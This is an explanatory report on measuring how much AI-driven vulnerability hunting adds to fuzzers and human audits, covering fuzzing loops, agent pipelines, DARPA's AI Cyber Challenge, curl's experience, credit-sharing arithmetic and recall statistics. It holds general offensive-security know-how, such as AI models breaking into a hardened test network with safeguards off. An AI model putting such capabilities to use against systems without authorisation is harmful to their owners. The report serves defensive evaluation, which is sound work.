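# Measuring How Much Security AI Red Teaming Adds to Fuzzing and Human Audits

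## What fuzzers, human auditors and AI red teams do

Organisations that write or run software test it for security flaws so that they can repair them before an intruder uses them. For about thirty years much of that work has come from two sources. Programs known as fuzzers feed the software huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes, and paid experts read the code or attack the running system by hand. Since 2023 vendors and researchers have added systems that use large language models to search code and networks for flaws, often with no human help after the first instruction. Vendors sell this as AI red teaming. (The same phrase also means testing AI models for harmful behaviour, which is a separate trade.)

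If a team already runs fuzzers around the clock and pays for a yearly audit, a list of flaws that a vendor's AI system has found in other people's software is poor evidence of what the system would add. The team's own fuzzers might have found some of those flaws within a month, its auditors might have caught others, and a few may not be flaws at all. To work out what the system would add, the team needs to know how each method finds flaws and what each tends to miss.

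### Bugs and vulnerabilities

A bug is a defect that makes a program behave in a way its makers did not intend. A vulnerability is a defect that lets someone break the system's security rules. An online shop that prints the wrong delivery date on its invoices has a bug. It has a vulnerability if a customer can read a stranger's invoice by changing the invoice number in the web address, because this breaks the rule that customers see only their own invoices, even if nobody wrote that rule down.

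Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, adopts a definition of a vulnerability based on "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", so unwritten rules count. The cause can be a configuration or a design decision as well as a coding mistake. Because policies differ, the same behaviour can be a vulnerability in one place and normal in another. Spring gives the example of a DNS server, which translates web names into network addresses. It should answer anyone on the internet if its owner runs it as a public service, but not if it serves one company's staff. Neither a human nor a software tester can always tell a flaw from intended behaviour without information about the owner's rules.

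### How a fuzzer works

The common modern type is the coverage-guided fuzzer, which keeps track of which parts of the program each input reaches. Before it can start, an engineer writes a harness, a small program that connects the fuzzer to the code under test. *SysFuSS* (2026), a paper on fuzzing the software inside hardware devices, gives the harness two jobs: it feeds in the input and it triggers execution. The engineer also compiles the target with extra instructions that record which code ran. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) sets out the rest as a short loop:

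1. The fuzzer picks a seed from its pool of sample inputs. People usually write the first seeds, and according to *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025) the choice tends to favour small seeds and ones that the fuzzer has not picked before.
2. It sets the number of variants to make from that seed.
3. It mutates the seed, for instance by flipping bits or deleting a chunk.
4. It runs the program on the variant.
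5. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the variant as a crashing input.
6. If the program survives but the variant reached code that no earlier input had reached, the variant joins the pool as a new seed. The fuzzer discards everything else.

The loop repeats until time runs out. Most of its power comes from step 6. For example, a program that opens image files might reject any file without the right opening bytes, then any with an impossible width. A fuzzer that detects only crashes has to guess an input that passes both checks at once. With coverage feedback, the fuzzer adds a variant that passes the first check to the pool and can build later variants from it.

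Many memory errors do not crash a program straight away, so testers usually add a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program at the first illegal memory access (the best known is AddressSanitizer). The result is a saved input that anyone can run again to see the same failure, which is very good evidence by the standards of security testing.

A fuzzer tests only the code that its harness calls, so its coverage of a large project can be patchy. The number of harnesses varied widely in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair flaws with no human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 24 open-source projects used in the scored part of the final had between one and 55 harnesses each. The organisers dropped five further challenges from the scoring because they had no harness.

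Fuzzers also struggle with inputs that random mutation is unlikely to produce. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists formats with strict internal structure, message sequences that must agree with each other, and code paths that run only when several conditions hold at once. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a real case in FFmpeg, a widely used video decoder. A video frame consists of sections called slices. Since 2003, FFmpeg's code had used the number 65,535 to mean "no slice owns this part of the picture", but had not limited how many slices a frame could have. This bug became a vulnerability in 2010, when a rewrite of the code let a frame with 65,536 slices make the decoder write outside its own memory. Fuzzers and human reviewers missed it for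 sixteen years, although FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs. The likely reason is that an ordinary video with a few slices already runs the relevant code, so adding a few hundred more produces little that a fuzzer would count as new. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw as critical and thought it would be hard to build a working attack on it.

Some flaws never cause a crash. In the shop example, the program runs normally while it hands over the stranger's invoice, and a fuzzer that waits for a crash treats this as a normal run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security firm's account of its tests of an OpenAI model, describes a case on a real phone. The model found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them without write permission. Neither flaw causes a crash, so neither triggers step 5. An engineer can add a check to the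 harness that halts the program when someone breaks a rule, but this works only for rules that somebody thought to write down.

### How audits and penetration tests work

In a code audit, experts read source code to find vulnerabilities. They agree on the scope with the owner, learn the design, and mark where outside data enters or a user gains privileges. The work is then narrow and repetitive. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare on searching its own code with AI, describes a human researcher as picking one thing, such as a complex feature or a class of attack, investigating it thoroughly, and then starting again elsewhere. An auditor who suspects a flaw writes a small test to confirm it.

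A commercial audit commonly takes two or three people one to several weeks, or longer for large or unusually sensitive code. The auditors give the code's owner a written report that normally covers each flaw's location, how to reproduce it, how serious it is and how to fix it, and they often return to check the fixes. Good reports also record which parts of the code the auditors read closely and which they skimmed. Anyone who later compares an AI system with the audit will need that record, because missing a flaw in a file nobody opened is different from missing one in a file somebody studied for two days.

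A penetration test attacks the running system under rules that the owner sets in advance. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classes this work as interactive and multi-step: the attacker surveys the target, picks tools, interprets the results and adapts when an attempt fails. A test often lasts a week or two. Its main product is a proven route to an agreed goal, such as control of the customer database, along with the weaknesses that made up the route. This shows the owner what an intruder could do, which an audit may leave open. But a penetration test is a poor way to count flaws, because one route is enough to reach the goal and the tester may not look for a second, even with time left.

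Human testers can find out what a system is supposed to allow. An auditor who sees a DNS server answering queries from strangers can ask the owner whether that is intended, and can infer from how an online shop works that invoices should be private. But testers have limited time, so they have to choose which code to read, and the code keeps changing after they leave.

### How the AI systems work

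The systems on sale in 2026 are agents, in which a language model works in a loop instead of answering a question once. It looks at the current state, chooses an action, carries it out with a tool and reasons about the result before choosing again. In the survey by Nie and colleagues, the tools include debuggers, code search and fuzzers.

Carlini and colleagues describe in unusual detail one such set-up, which they used with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. They put the program and its source code in an isolated container. The model first ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting flaws. A file of constants scores 1, and one that parses raw data from the internet scores 5. Separate copies of the model then take one file each, starting with the highest scores, with a prompt that is little more than a request to find a vulnerability.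 Each copy reads the code, proposes a flaw, runs the program to test it, and repeats these steps as needed. It returns either no finding or a report containing an input that demonstrates the flaw. Another copy then reviews the report to judge whether the finding is real and interesting.

The cost of AI red teaming depends on the number of runs, whereas an auditor charges by the day. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets a remote attacker crash the machine. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50. As Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the realistic budget is the cost of all the runs.

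Cloudflare found that simply pointing a general coding agent at a repository did badly. On a hundred thousand lines of code, it estimates, one agent session usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent before the model's working memory fills up. So the company split the job into stages:

- Agents read the repository and write a map of it: how to build it, where outsiders can get in, and which parts are worth attacking.
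- About fifty agents hunt at once, each with one class of attack and a hint about where to look, and each able to compile and run test code.
- A separate agent, with different instructions and no power to report flaws of its own, tries to disprove each finding.
- Others merge findings that share a cause, trace whether an outsider's input can reach the flaw, and write the report.

Cloudflare also calls this surrounding software a harness, but it is unrelated to a fuzzing harness. Cloudflare considers the tracing stage the most important, since a flaw that no outsider can reach may not matter. Its assessment of the whole system is a practitioner's impression, and Cloudflare gives no error rates for the separate stages.

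Because the model infers what the code is meant to do, it can flag a possible missing login check, which a plain fuzzer cannot. Such flaws are harder to confirm than memory errors. Carlini and colleagues had seen no false positives among their FFmpeg memory errors because AddressSanitizer verified each one, but they had no comparable tool for logic flaws. The findings that are most clearly beyond a fuzzer therefore often take the most human effort to check.

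These models are now good at attacking systems as well as reading code. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, though nobody had planted a way in. The network had no human defenders, and the faster model took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges against real products and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest class.

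### From suspicion to repair

A suspected flaw, whether it comes from a fuzzer, a human auditor or an AI red team, is only a candidate until someone checks whether it is real, new and serious. This checking is called triage, and it can be most of the work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

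A severity rating estimates how much harm a flaw could do, usually on the CVSS scale from 0 to 10. The rating depends on how people deploy the software and what an attacker needs beforehand, which may not be clear from the source code. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes 27 findings, 14 of which the model had given the wrong severity, nearly always too high.

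A CVE is a public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability, such as CVE-2026-4747 for a flaw that Mythos Preview found in the FreeBSD operating system. Many vulnerabilities never receive one, so the number of CVEs can be much lower than the number of findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared 442 CVEs with 37,966 reported findings from Anthropic. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maintainers privately and publishes only after a fix or a deadline, which for Anthropic is 90 days plus 45.

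### Where the methods run together

Fuzzers, people and AI systems overlap, so a team can't compare them side by side as three separate treatments. Zhang and colleagues show from the teams' code that all seven finalists in DARPA's competition ran fuzzers. Six also had language models write seeds. Five had models try to write inputs that trigger a flaw, and passed those attempts, including the failures, to the fuzzers to build on. Three gave the models information about what the fuzzers had reached.

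One finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, found flaws mainly with conventional fuzzing and program analysis, and used language models only for supporting tasks such as writing seeds. It came second in points for proving that flaws existed, with 70.1 against the winner's 79.6. This is weak evidence about language models, because technical failures disabled or slowed several rivals and the models of August 2025 were much weaker than today's. It is better evidence that an "AI system" can get much of its score from fuzzing.

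A fuzzer and an AI model can also share credit for a single flaw. In November 2024 Syzkaller, a fuzzer for the Linux kernel, reported an error that it classed as an illegal memory read. Starting from that report, Mythos Preview took half a day and under $1,000 to build an attack that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. Before a test begins, the buyer has to decide whether showing the severity of a flaw that a fuzzer already found counts as "adding" something. The buyer also has to settle the budget, because a team that compares a vendor's findings with those of its own fuzzers may be comparing two fuzzers, one of them running on far more machines. Each finalist in DARPA's competition, for example, had $85,000 of cloud computing on top of $50,000 of language-model use.

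## Defining what AI red teaming adds

### Four questions in one

A buyer who asks what an AI red team would add could be asking whether it would find flaws that the present testing misses, find the same flaws sooner, find them for less money, or justify more trust in the software if it found nothing. A system can do well on one of these and badly on the others, so it helps to know which decision the buyer has to make.

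A team deciding whether to pay for AI red teaming in addition to its fuzzers and yearly audit needs to know how many additional flaws the red teaming would find.

Speed matters for deciding when to test. Suppose an AI system finds 30 flaws in March that the annual audit would also find in November. A count in December would show that the system added nothing to the list, but the team would have had eight more months to repair the flaws, leaving intruders less time to use them. A count in June would show 30 added flaws, so any count needs a stated period.

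A team asks the cost question when it wants to shrink or drop something it already pays for. *OverrideFuzz* (2026), a paper on fuzzing the programs that run scripts, suggests that dropping the fuzzers would be a mistake. Using a language model to work through candidate inputs one by one costs money for each piece of text it processes. A fuzzer can do the same job with cheap machine time, which leaves the model for judgments that require understanding the code. The paper argues this without measuring it.

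Confidence matters to whoever decides when software can ship or testing can stop. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme set no minimum amount of fuzzing and no tolerable level of remaining risk, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience. Böhme also points out that a clean fuzzing run gives assurance only about the kinds of flaw the fuzzer can recognise. An AI system that looks for other kinds might therefore add some confidence even when it reports nothing.

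It may be less than the buyer hopes. In May 2026 somebody with access to Claude Mythos Preview scanned curl, a program and library for moving data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. The resulting report listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities. According to curl's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), the project's own advisory, versions 7.88.0 to 8.20.0 contained one, a use-after-free, in which a program goes on using memory that it has already released. Version 8.20.0 was the latest release when the scan took place. AISLE, a security firm with its own AI system, found the flaw, as SecurityWeek (2026) reported. The curl project rates it Low, because it needs an option that almost nobody uses. But the next release, in June, fixed eighteen vulnerabilities in all, Stenberg (2026) announced, so a nearly empty report from a strong model had been poor evidence that little was left. (Estimating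 the number of flaws that nobody has found is a statistical problem of its own.)

### Added findings

The question about extra flaws has a precise form. Added findings are the valid flaws that all the methods find between them, minus the valid flaws that fuzzing and the audit find between them, within the same stated period and a fixed budget. If F, H and A are the sets of valid flaws that the fuzzers, the human auditors and the AI system find, then

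added findings = |F ∪ H ∪ A| − |F ∪ H|

where ∪ merges sets without counting any flaw twice, and the bars give the number of flaws in the merged set.

A vendor's headline figure is usually the total number of reports from its system, including invalid ones and flaws that the baseline would have caught. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects, sent curl 45 vulnerability reports. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

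Even five is probably too high a count of added findings. Stenberg thinks someone else would likely have found and reported the same flaws, since many people now run capable AI tools on curl. The baseline for a famous open-source project already includes these outside searches. A company with private code gets no such help, so the same scanner might add more there.

### A worked example

Suppose that over one year a team's fuzzers find 40 valid flaws, its auditors find 30 and an AI system finds 50. The fuzzers and auditors have 12 flaws in common, the fuzzers and the AI system have 20, and the auditors and the AI system have 17. Each of these overlaps includes the 5 flaws that all three find.

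The baseline found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 flaws. The AI system found 50, including 20 that the fuzzers also found and 17 that the auditors also found. Five flaws are in both overlaps, so we add them back once after subtracting both overlaps. The AI system alone therefore found 50 − 20 − 17 + 5 = 18 flaws, and the three methods together found 58 + 18 = 76.

The vendor's figure of 50 flaws and the team's figure of 18 more than it would have had without the AI system are both correct. They differ only because of the order of counting. If the fuzzers are counted first, the auditors second and the AI system last, they are credited with 40, 18 and 18 flaws. If the AI system is counted first, the fuzzers second and the auditors last, they are credited with 50, 20 and 6. Both orders total 76 flaws in the same software.

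Before the Mythos scan, the curl project had already used AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, on top of years of fuzzing and several paid audits. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that those three tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. The Mythos report then listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the maintainers accepted one. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the earlier tools and attributed the excitement mainly to marketing, but he notes that the first tools had many more bugs to find, and easier ones. The single finding therefore doesn't show whether Mythos was better or worse than the others, but it is a fairly good measure of what one more scan added for curl that month.

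A method applied after others can still be productive. The AI system in *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) found new bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, in the same environment where Google's Big Sleep agent had already found vulnerabilities. The system starts from known bugs and looks for related ones, so earlier finds can help it.

Curl could not have built the table of overlaps for its own tools because it fixed each tool's findings before running the next, so later tools could not find the same flaws. To measure overlap, a team has to run every method on the same frozen version of the code and keep the results separate until all of them have finished.

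### Sharing the credit

When several methods find the same flaw, the simplest rule is to split the credit equally among them. The AI system gets a full point for a flaw that only it found, half a point for one that only it and the fuzzers found, and a third of a point for one that the fuzzers and human auditors both found too.

| Found by | Flaws | Credit to fuzzing | Credit to audit | Credit to AI |
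|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing only | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Audit only | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| AI only | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Fuzzing and audit | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Fuzzing and AI | 15 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Audit and AI | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| All three | 5 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Total | 76 | 25.67 | 17.17 | 33.17 |

The AI system gets about 33, fuzzing 26 and the audit 17. These figures are each method's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. To calculate it, one lists every order in which the members could have joined, notes how much each adds on arrival, and averages. For a single flaw, whichever finder arrives first takes the whole point. In a random order each finder is equally likely to be first, so with three finders each averages a third, which is the equal split. Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Using the Shapley Value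 to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, list four properties that no other rule has together:

- The shares add up to the total.
- A member that never changes the result gets nothing.
- Two members with identical effects get identical shares.
- Shares for two separate scores can simply be added, so a team can work out the credit flaw by flaw.

Fréchette and colleagues wanted a fair way to compare SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. A solver's standalone score is what it adds when counted first. Its marginal contribution is what the group would lose without it, which is what it adds when counted last. Either measure can mislead. In one track of a 2014 competition, two near-identical versions of a solver called Riss each solved 172 problems, yet each had a marginal contribution of zero. Similarly, if a team bought two AI red teams built on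 the same model, each would seem to add almost nothing, and a manager who therefore cancelled both could lose a good deal of security.

Yet equal-split credit, or Shapley value, is the wrong figure for deciding what to buy. *A case study of algorithm selection for the traveling thief problem* (2016) compared programs for a puzzle that combines route planning with packing a bag. The program with the lowest Shapley value, and the lowest score on its own, had the highest marginal contribution, so pruning the set by Shapley value would have removed the program that the others could least replace.

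The right figure for what AI red teaming adds depends on the buyer's situation. For a young project with no fuzzing and no audit, it is 50, since there is nothing else to overlap with. It is 30 for a team with only fuzzers (50 − 20) and 33 for a team with only an audit (50 − 17), which is close to the equal-split figure of 33.17 by coincidence. For the team in the example, which has both and will keep both, it is 18. A team that would cancel the audit to pay for the AI system should compare the two programmes directly. Fuzzing plus audit finds 58, and fuzzing plus AI finds 70 (40 + 50 − 20). Dropping the fuzzers instead would give 63. The equal-split figure suits questions about work already done, such as how to divide a bonus or describe the year to a board.

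This arithmetic assumes that each method could have found its flaws alone, which is often untrue. Google (2024) used a language model to write harnesses for projects in OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service for open-source software. Fuzzers running these harnesses found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that already had hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. One, in the encryption library OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and Google thinks the existing human-written harnesses could not have exposed it. Finding that flaw took both the model and the fuzzers, so each has a marginal contribution of one, and adding the two counts the flaw twice. The Shapley calculation gives each a half. For a buyer who already has the fuzzers, the whole flaw counts as added by the AI system. The safest way to measure the addition is therefore to run the whole programme with the AI system and again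 without it, because merging separate lists of findings would miss the flaws that take two methods to find.

### Weighting by severity and exploitability

The counts so far weigh every flaw equally, whether it crashes an obscure option or lets an attacker take over the machine. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of testing OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system of almost four million lines. Source-code scanners found the most vulnerabilities, but people attacking the system by hand without a script found more severe ones. Each method found flaws that the others missed. The study covered only one application and took part of its data from students' coursework, but the split between number and severity is plausible.

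Weighting flaws by severity can easily reverse a ranking. Suppose that all 18 flaws that only the AI system found are minor, and that of the 6 that only the auditors found, two are severe and four are minor. By count, the AI system adds three times as much as the audit. If a minor flaw scores 1 and a severe one scores 10, the AI system adds 18 points and the audit adds 4 + 20 = 24. The audit adds more whenever a severe flaw is worth more than seven minor ones.

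AISLE has 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person. Anthropic's OSS Scanner has the five Low ones from November and one that curl rated High, which let a malicious server run its own code on the victim's machine during an upload. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that curl had published only two other High vulnerabilities since 2021, the later one in 2023, so none of AISLE's 35 was High. Even if all 35 were Low, the High flaw would have to count for more than 30 Low ones for the scanner's total to exceed AISLE's.

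Whether it should weigh that much depends partly on exploitability, the chance that an attacker could use the flaw. To exploit this one, an attacker must get the victim to upload about 135 kilobytes to a hostile server, know the victim's type of processor, and rely on a particular pattern of memory use that differs between systems. Stenberg expects that most attempts would only cause a crash, so the project kept its rating below Critical. One reasonable weight is the harm a flaw would do multiplied by the chance that someone manages to exploit it, so a flaw that no outsider can reach gets a weight of zero.

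Raters will disagree about how severe a flaw is. Curl rates the use-after-free Low, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), the entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists it at 9.8 out of 10, which is Critical. A team that takes its weights from curl and a vendor that takes them from a public database could reach opposite conclusions from the same list of flaws. It's better to fix the weights before the test and have one person rate every flaw without knowing who found it. If the winner changes when a severe flaw counts as five minor ones instead of ten, the team should report both results.

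### Giving the baseline the same budget

The 18 added findings in the example came from a programme that cost more than the baseline. Spending the extra money on auditor days or fuzzing hours would also have found something. Suppose the AI system costs as much as ten more days of the auditors' time, and that in those ten days they would have found nine flaws outside the original 58, including four of the AI system's 18. The team would then find 76 flaws with the AI system or 67 with the extra auditor days. The AI system adds nine more because it finds 14 flaws that the auditors would have missed, while they would have found five that it misses. Paying for both would bring the total to 81.

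More human auditing may be a reasonable alternative to AI red teaming. Elder and colleagues found that manual testing uncovered vulnerabilities at an hourly rate comparable to or better than that of automated tools. Those tools predate today's AI agents, so the result is weak evidence of how people and agents would compare now, but it does suggest that an extra day of human auditing is useful.

The benefit of extra fuzzing is harder to estimate because it depends on how the money is spent. After hundreds of thousands of hours with the same harnesses, another thousand would probably find little, while an engineer's week spent on new harnesses might find a lot, as the OpenSSL case suggests. A fair comparison spends the extra money as a competent team would have, not on more hours with an exhausted fuzzer, which is the easiest baseline for a vendor's system to beat.

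The AI system's budget must also include all the work behind its findings. AISLE's results at curl took several engineers a lot of time over about a year, and Stenberg credits a team of skilled people as well as the software. The budget must include the maintainers' time too, because they had to assess 45 reports to get five vulnerabilities.

The direct way to measure the "nine flaws in ten days" figure is to pay auditors who have not seen the AI system's results to work the extra days at least once, on the same frozen version of the code.

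## Testing on planted and past flaws

The team in the worked example found 76 flaws with all three methods, but its software might have held 80 flaws or 800. Calculating recall, the share of existing flaws that a tester finds, requires the total, which nobody knows for ordinary software. A team can measure recall only on code where somebody has a list of flaws that the tester has not seen.

### Where the list comes from

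An engineer can plant flaws by editing working code and recording where each one is. The engineer then knows exactly how many were planted, can choose kinds that matter to the buyer, and leaves no public record that a model could have been trained on. But the flaws are only as realistic as the engineer can make them.

Real mistakes come from a project's history. A tester picks a vulnerability that the maintainers have fixed, then either uses the version from before the fix or removes the fix from the current code. The fix, the advisory and often a blog post are on the web, so a language model may have been trained on them. A project's history also includes only the flaws that somebody found. For example, a list drawn from fuzzers' crash reports won't include missing login checks, even if the software has many of them.

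Privately reported, unpublished flaws are real and are not in the AI model's training data. They are scarce, and each one stops being a clean test once its advisory is published.

Whatever its source, each flaw needs an input that triggers it, so that a grader can check whether the tool found that flaw or a different one nearby. This requirement excludes many flaws. Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *CODE-AUGUR*, looked for flaws disclosed between February and April 2026 in widely used open-source projects. They found 45, of which 29 had a public input and 24 had one that worked reliably. Flaws that are easy to demonstrate are probably also easier to find, so recall on those 24 may well be higher than it would have been on all 45.

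### From LAVA-M to CyberGym

Fuzzing researchers met most of these problems before language models arrived. In 2016, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues published LAVA-M, a set of 2,265 flaws planted in four small Linux utilities. Their tool looked for input bytes that a program reads but hardly uses, then added code that makes an illegal memory access when four of those bytes equal a chosen number. The utility `who` contains 2,136 of the flaws, so recall on the whole set depends almost entirely on that program.

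A fuzzer guessing at random has about one chance in four billion of hitting a given four-byte number, and early fuzzers did badly on LAVA-M. Later fuzzers recorded each comparison the program made and copied the expected number into the input. Redqueen (2019), which works this way, found more flaws in LAVA-M than the benchmark's makers had listed. By then, a high score mostly showed that a fuzzer could copy expected numbers into its input. Klees and colleagues had already warned in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) that such planted flaws might not resemble real ones.

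Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer built Magma (2020) from 118 real flaws in the histories of seven open-source projects. They put each flaw back into a recent version of its project by hand and added a small check beside it. The check records whether an input reached the flawed code and whether it also met the conditions that trigger the flaw, since a fuzzer can run flawed code thousands of times without triggering it. Restoring flaws by hand is slow, and the surrounding code may have changed so much that no input can trigger the flaw any more. Every tool then misses it, which makes recall look lower than it is. Magma is also biased toward the kinds of flaws people find, because somebody had already found all of its flaws.

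Past flaws are a less reliable test for language models than for fuzzers, because language models can read published advisories. CyberGym, which Wang, Shi and colleagues published in 2025, has 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. In its main task, the AI system receives the unrepaired code and a written description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. This tests whether a system can demonstrate a flaw that somebody has described to it, so a vendor would be wrong to quote a CyberGym score as a detection rate.

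### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's competition was a much larger secret test, and it covered complete AI systems. The organisers planted flaws in mature open-source projects written in C and Java. Each system had to submit an input that triggered a flaw through a supplied harness. In a full scan, the system searched the whole project. In a delta scan, it received a recent code change and had to determine whether the change introduced a flaw.

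According to DARPA, the competing systems identified 37% of the planted flaws in the 2024 semifinal and 86% in the 2025 final, where the average cost was about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. Recall cannot be calculated for real flaws, because nobody knows how many the projects contained.

Both percentages count a flaw as found if any team's system found it. The 86% is therefore the combined result of seven systems, whereas a buyer would normally get one. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each team's results for the final's 40 flaws in C and C++. The overall winner, Team Atlanta, found 29 (73%). Sheng and colleagues' own entry, which came fourth, found 14 (35%).

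The rise from 37% to 86% is also a poor measure of progress, because the flaws, budgets and competing teams all changed between the rounds. The semifinal allowed each system four hours and $100 of model use per challenge, and the finalists had far more to spend. The $152 is the cost per task, whether or not the task produced a flaw, and excludes the cost of engineering the systems.

### Thirty-six out of forty

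After the competition, Sheng and colleagues rebuilt their system as FuzzingBrain V2 and ran it on the same 40 flaws. Some agents list suspicious places in the code, another tries to rule each one out, and another writes inputs to trigger those that remain, while fuzzers run alongside. The system found 36 of the flaws, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, found 26.

36 out of 40 is 90%, but another 40 flaws of the same sort would have given a somewhat different score. A 95% interval allows for this by giving the range of true recall values that are reasonably compatible with the result. For small samples a good choice is Wilson's formula, in which p is the observed share, n the number of flaws, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

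(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 40, the centre is 0.865 and the margin is 0.095, so the interval runs from 77% to 96%. Claude Code's interval runs from 50% to 78%. Shrinking the margin to about five points at 90% recall would take roughly 140 flaws instead of 40.

Even the range of 77% to 96% is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the 40 flaws as independent. The 20 full-scan flaws came from only seven scans, and six of those flaws came from one scan of the network analyser Wireshark. A system that handles Wireshark's code well is likely to find several of the six.

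Both tools were tested on the same flaws, but the two intervals treat their scores as if they came from separate samples, so the slight overlap is a poor guide to whether the difference between the tools is luck. Only the flaws that one tool found and the other missed are evidence about which is better. If the tools were equally good, each of those flaws would be equally likely to have been found by either one. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for this, calculates how often coin tosses would give a split at least as lopsided as the observed one.

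The totals are enough to apply it here. FuzzingBrain V2 missed four flaws, so Claude Code found at most four that FuzzingBrain V2 did not, and the split lies between 10–0 and 14–4. Fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 10–0, in either direction, about 0.2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 14–4 about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation in either case.

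A paired test cannot rule out other explanations. Sheng and colleagues had competed on these challenges before rebuilding their system, so they knew what sort of flaw the old version had missed. However, Claude Code had up to two hours of human guidance on each challenge, which should have helped it.

### Which part found the flaw

In Code-Augur, a system built by Luo and colleagues, an agent reads the code and reports anything suspicious. Where the agent judges the code safe, it writes the assumption behind that judgment into the program as a check, and a fuzzer then tries to break the check. In gpsd, a program that reads data from GPS receivers, the agent assumed that the number of visible satellites never exceeds 184, the number of channels the program allows for. A crafted packet can set that number to 256. The fuzzer broke the check, which led the agent to code that reads past the end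 of a list.

Luo and colleagues ran the system with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 39 flaws from the competition. It found 33 of them and 26 unlisted flaws, 59 in all. They credit 29 of the 59 to the agent's reading of the code, 21 to broken assumptions and 9 to ordinary fuzzer crashes. The 59 include unlisted flaws, so none of these shares is a recall figure. The 26 extra flaws show how incomplete a list of planted flaws can be.

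As with whole methods, the number of flaws credited to one part of a system can differ a lot from the number the system would miss without it. In FuzzingBrain V2, a background fuzzer, which got some of its starting inputs from a model, was credited with 21 of the 36 flaws. When Sheng and colleagues switched it off, the system still found 35. When they instead removed the fuzzing aimed at the suspicious places, the system found 19.

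Code-Augur found 33 of the 39 flaws, and Claude Code, with the same model, found 32. The project-by-project results show that Code-Augur found at least three flaws that Claude Code missed, and Claude Code at least two that Code-Augur missed, so the test gives no reason to think that either has better recall. Code-Augur found more unlisted flaws, 26 against Claude Code's 12. But across both of Luo and colleagues' sets, an audit cost $45 on average with Code-Augur and $16 with Claude Code. Three runs of Claude Code would have cost about as much as one of Code-Augur and might have closed some of the gap, but Luo and colleagues did not try this.

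Gondar, a system from members of the winning team, searches Java programs for places where the code does something dangerous, such as running a command or opening a file. One agent writes inputs that reach such a place, another tries to turn those inputs into attacks, and both exchange inputs with Jazzer, a standard Java fuzzer. In *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*, Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Gondar on 54 flaws: 19 from past CVEs, 20 from the competition and 15 they planted. Gondar triggered 41 of them with its best model, compared with 8 for Jazzer alone.

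They also ran Jazzer on about 17 times as many processor cores for twice as long. This cost $3,264, compared with $3,051 for Gondar, and Jazzer still triggered 8 flaws. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports that half the targets had reached 95% of their final coverage within 15 minutes. Although the budgets were about equal, Jazzer was an easy baseline to beat because the extra money went on fuzzing that had little left to find.

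Seven of the flaws needed both the agents and the fuzzer. One was in Apache ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The agent built archive files that were close to a working attack, and mutations by the fuzzer, Jazzer, supplied the last change.

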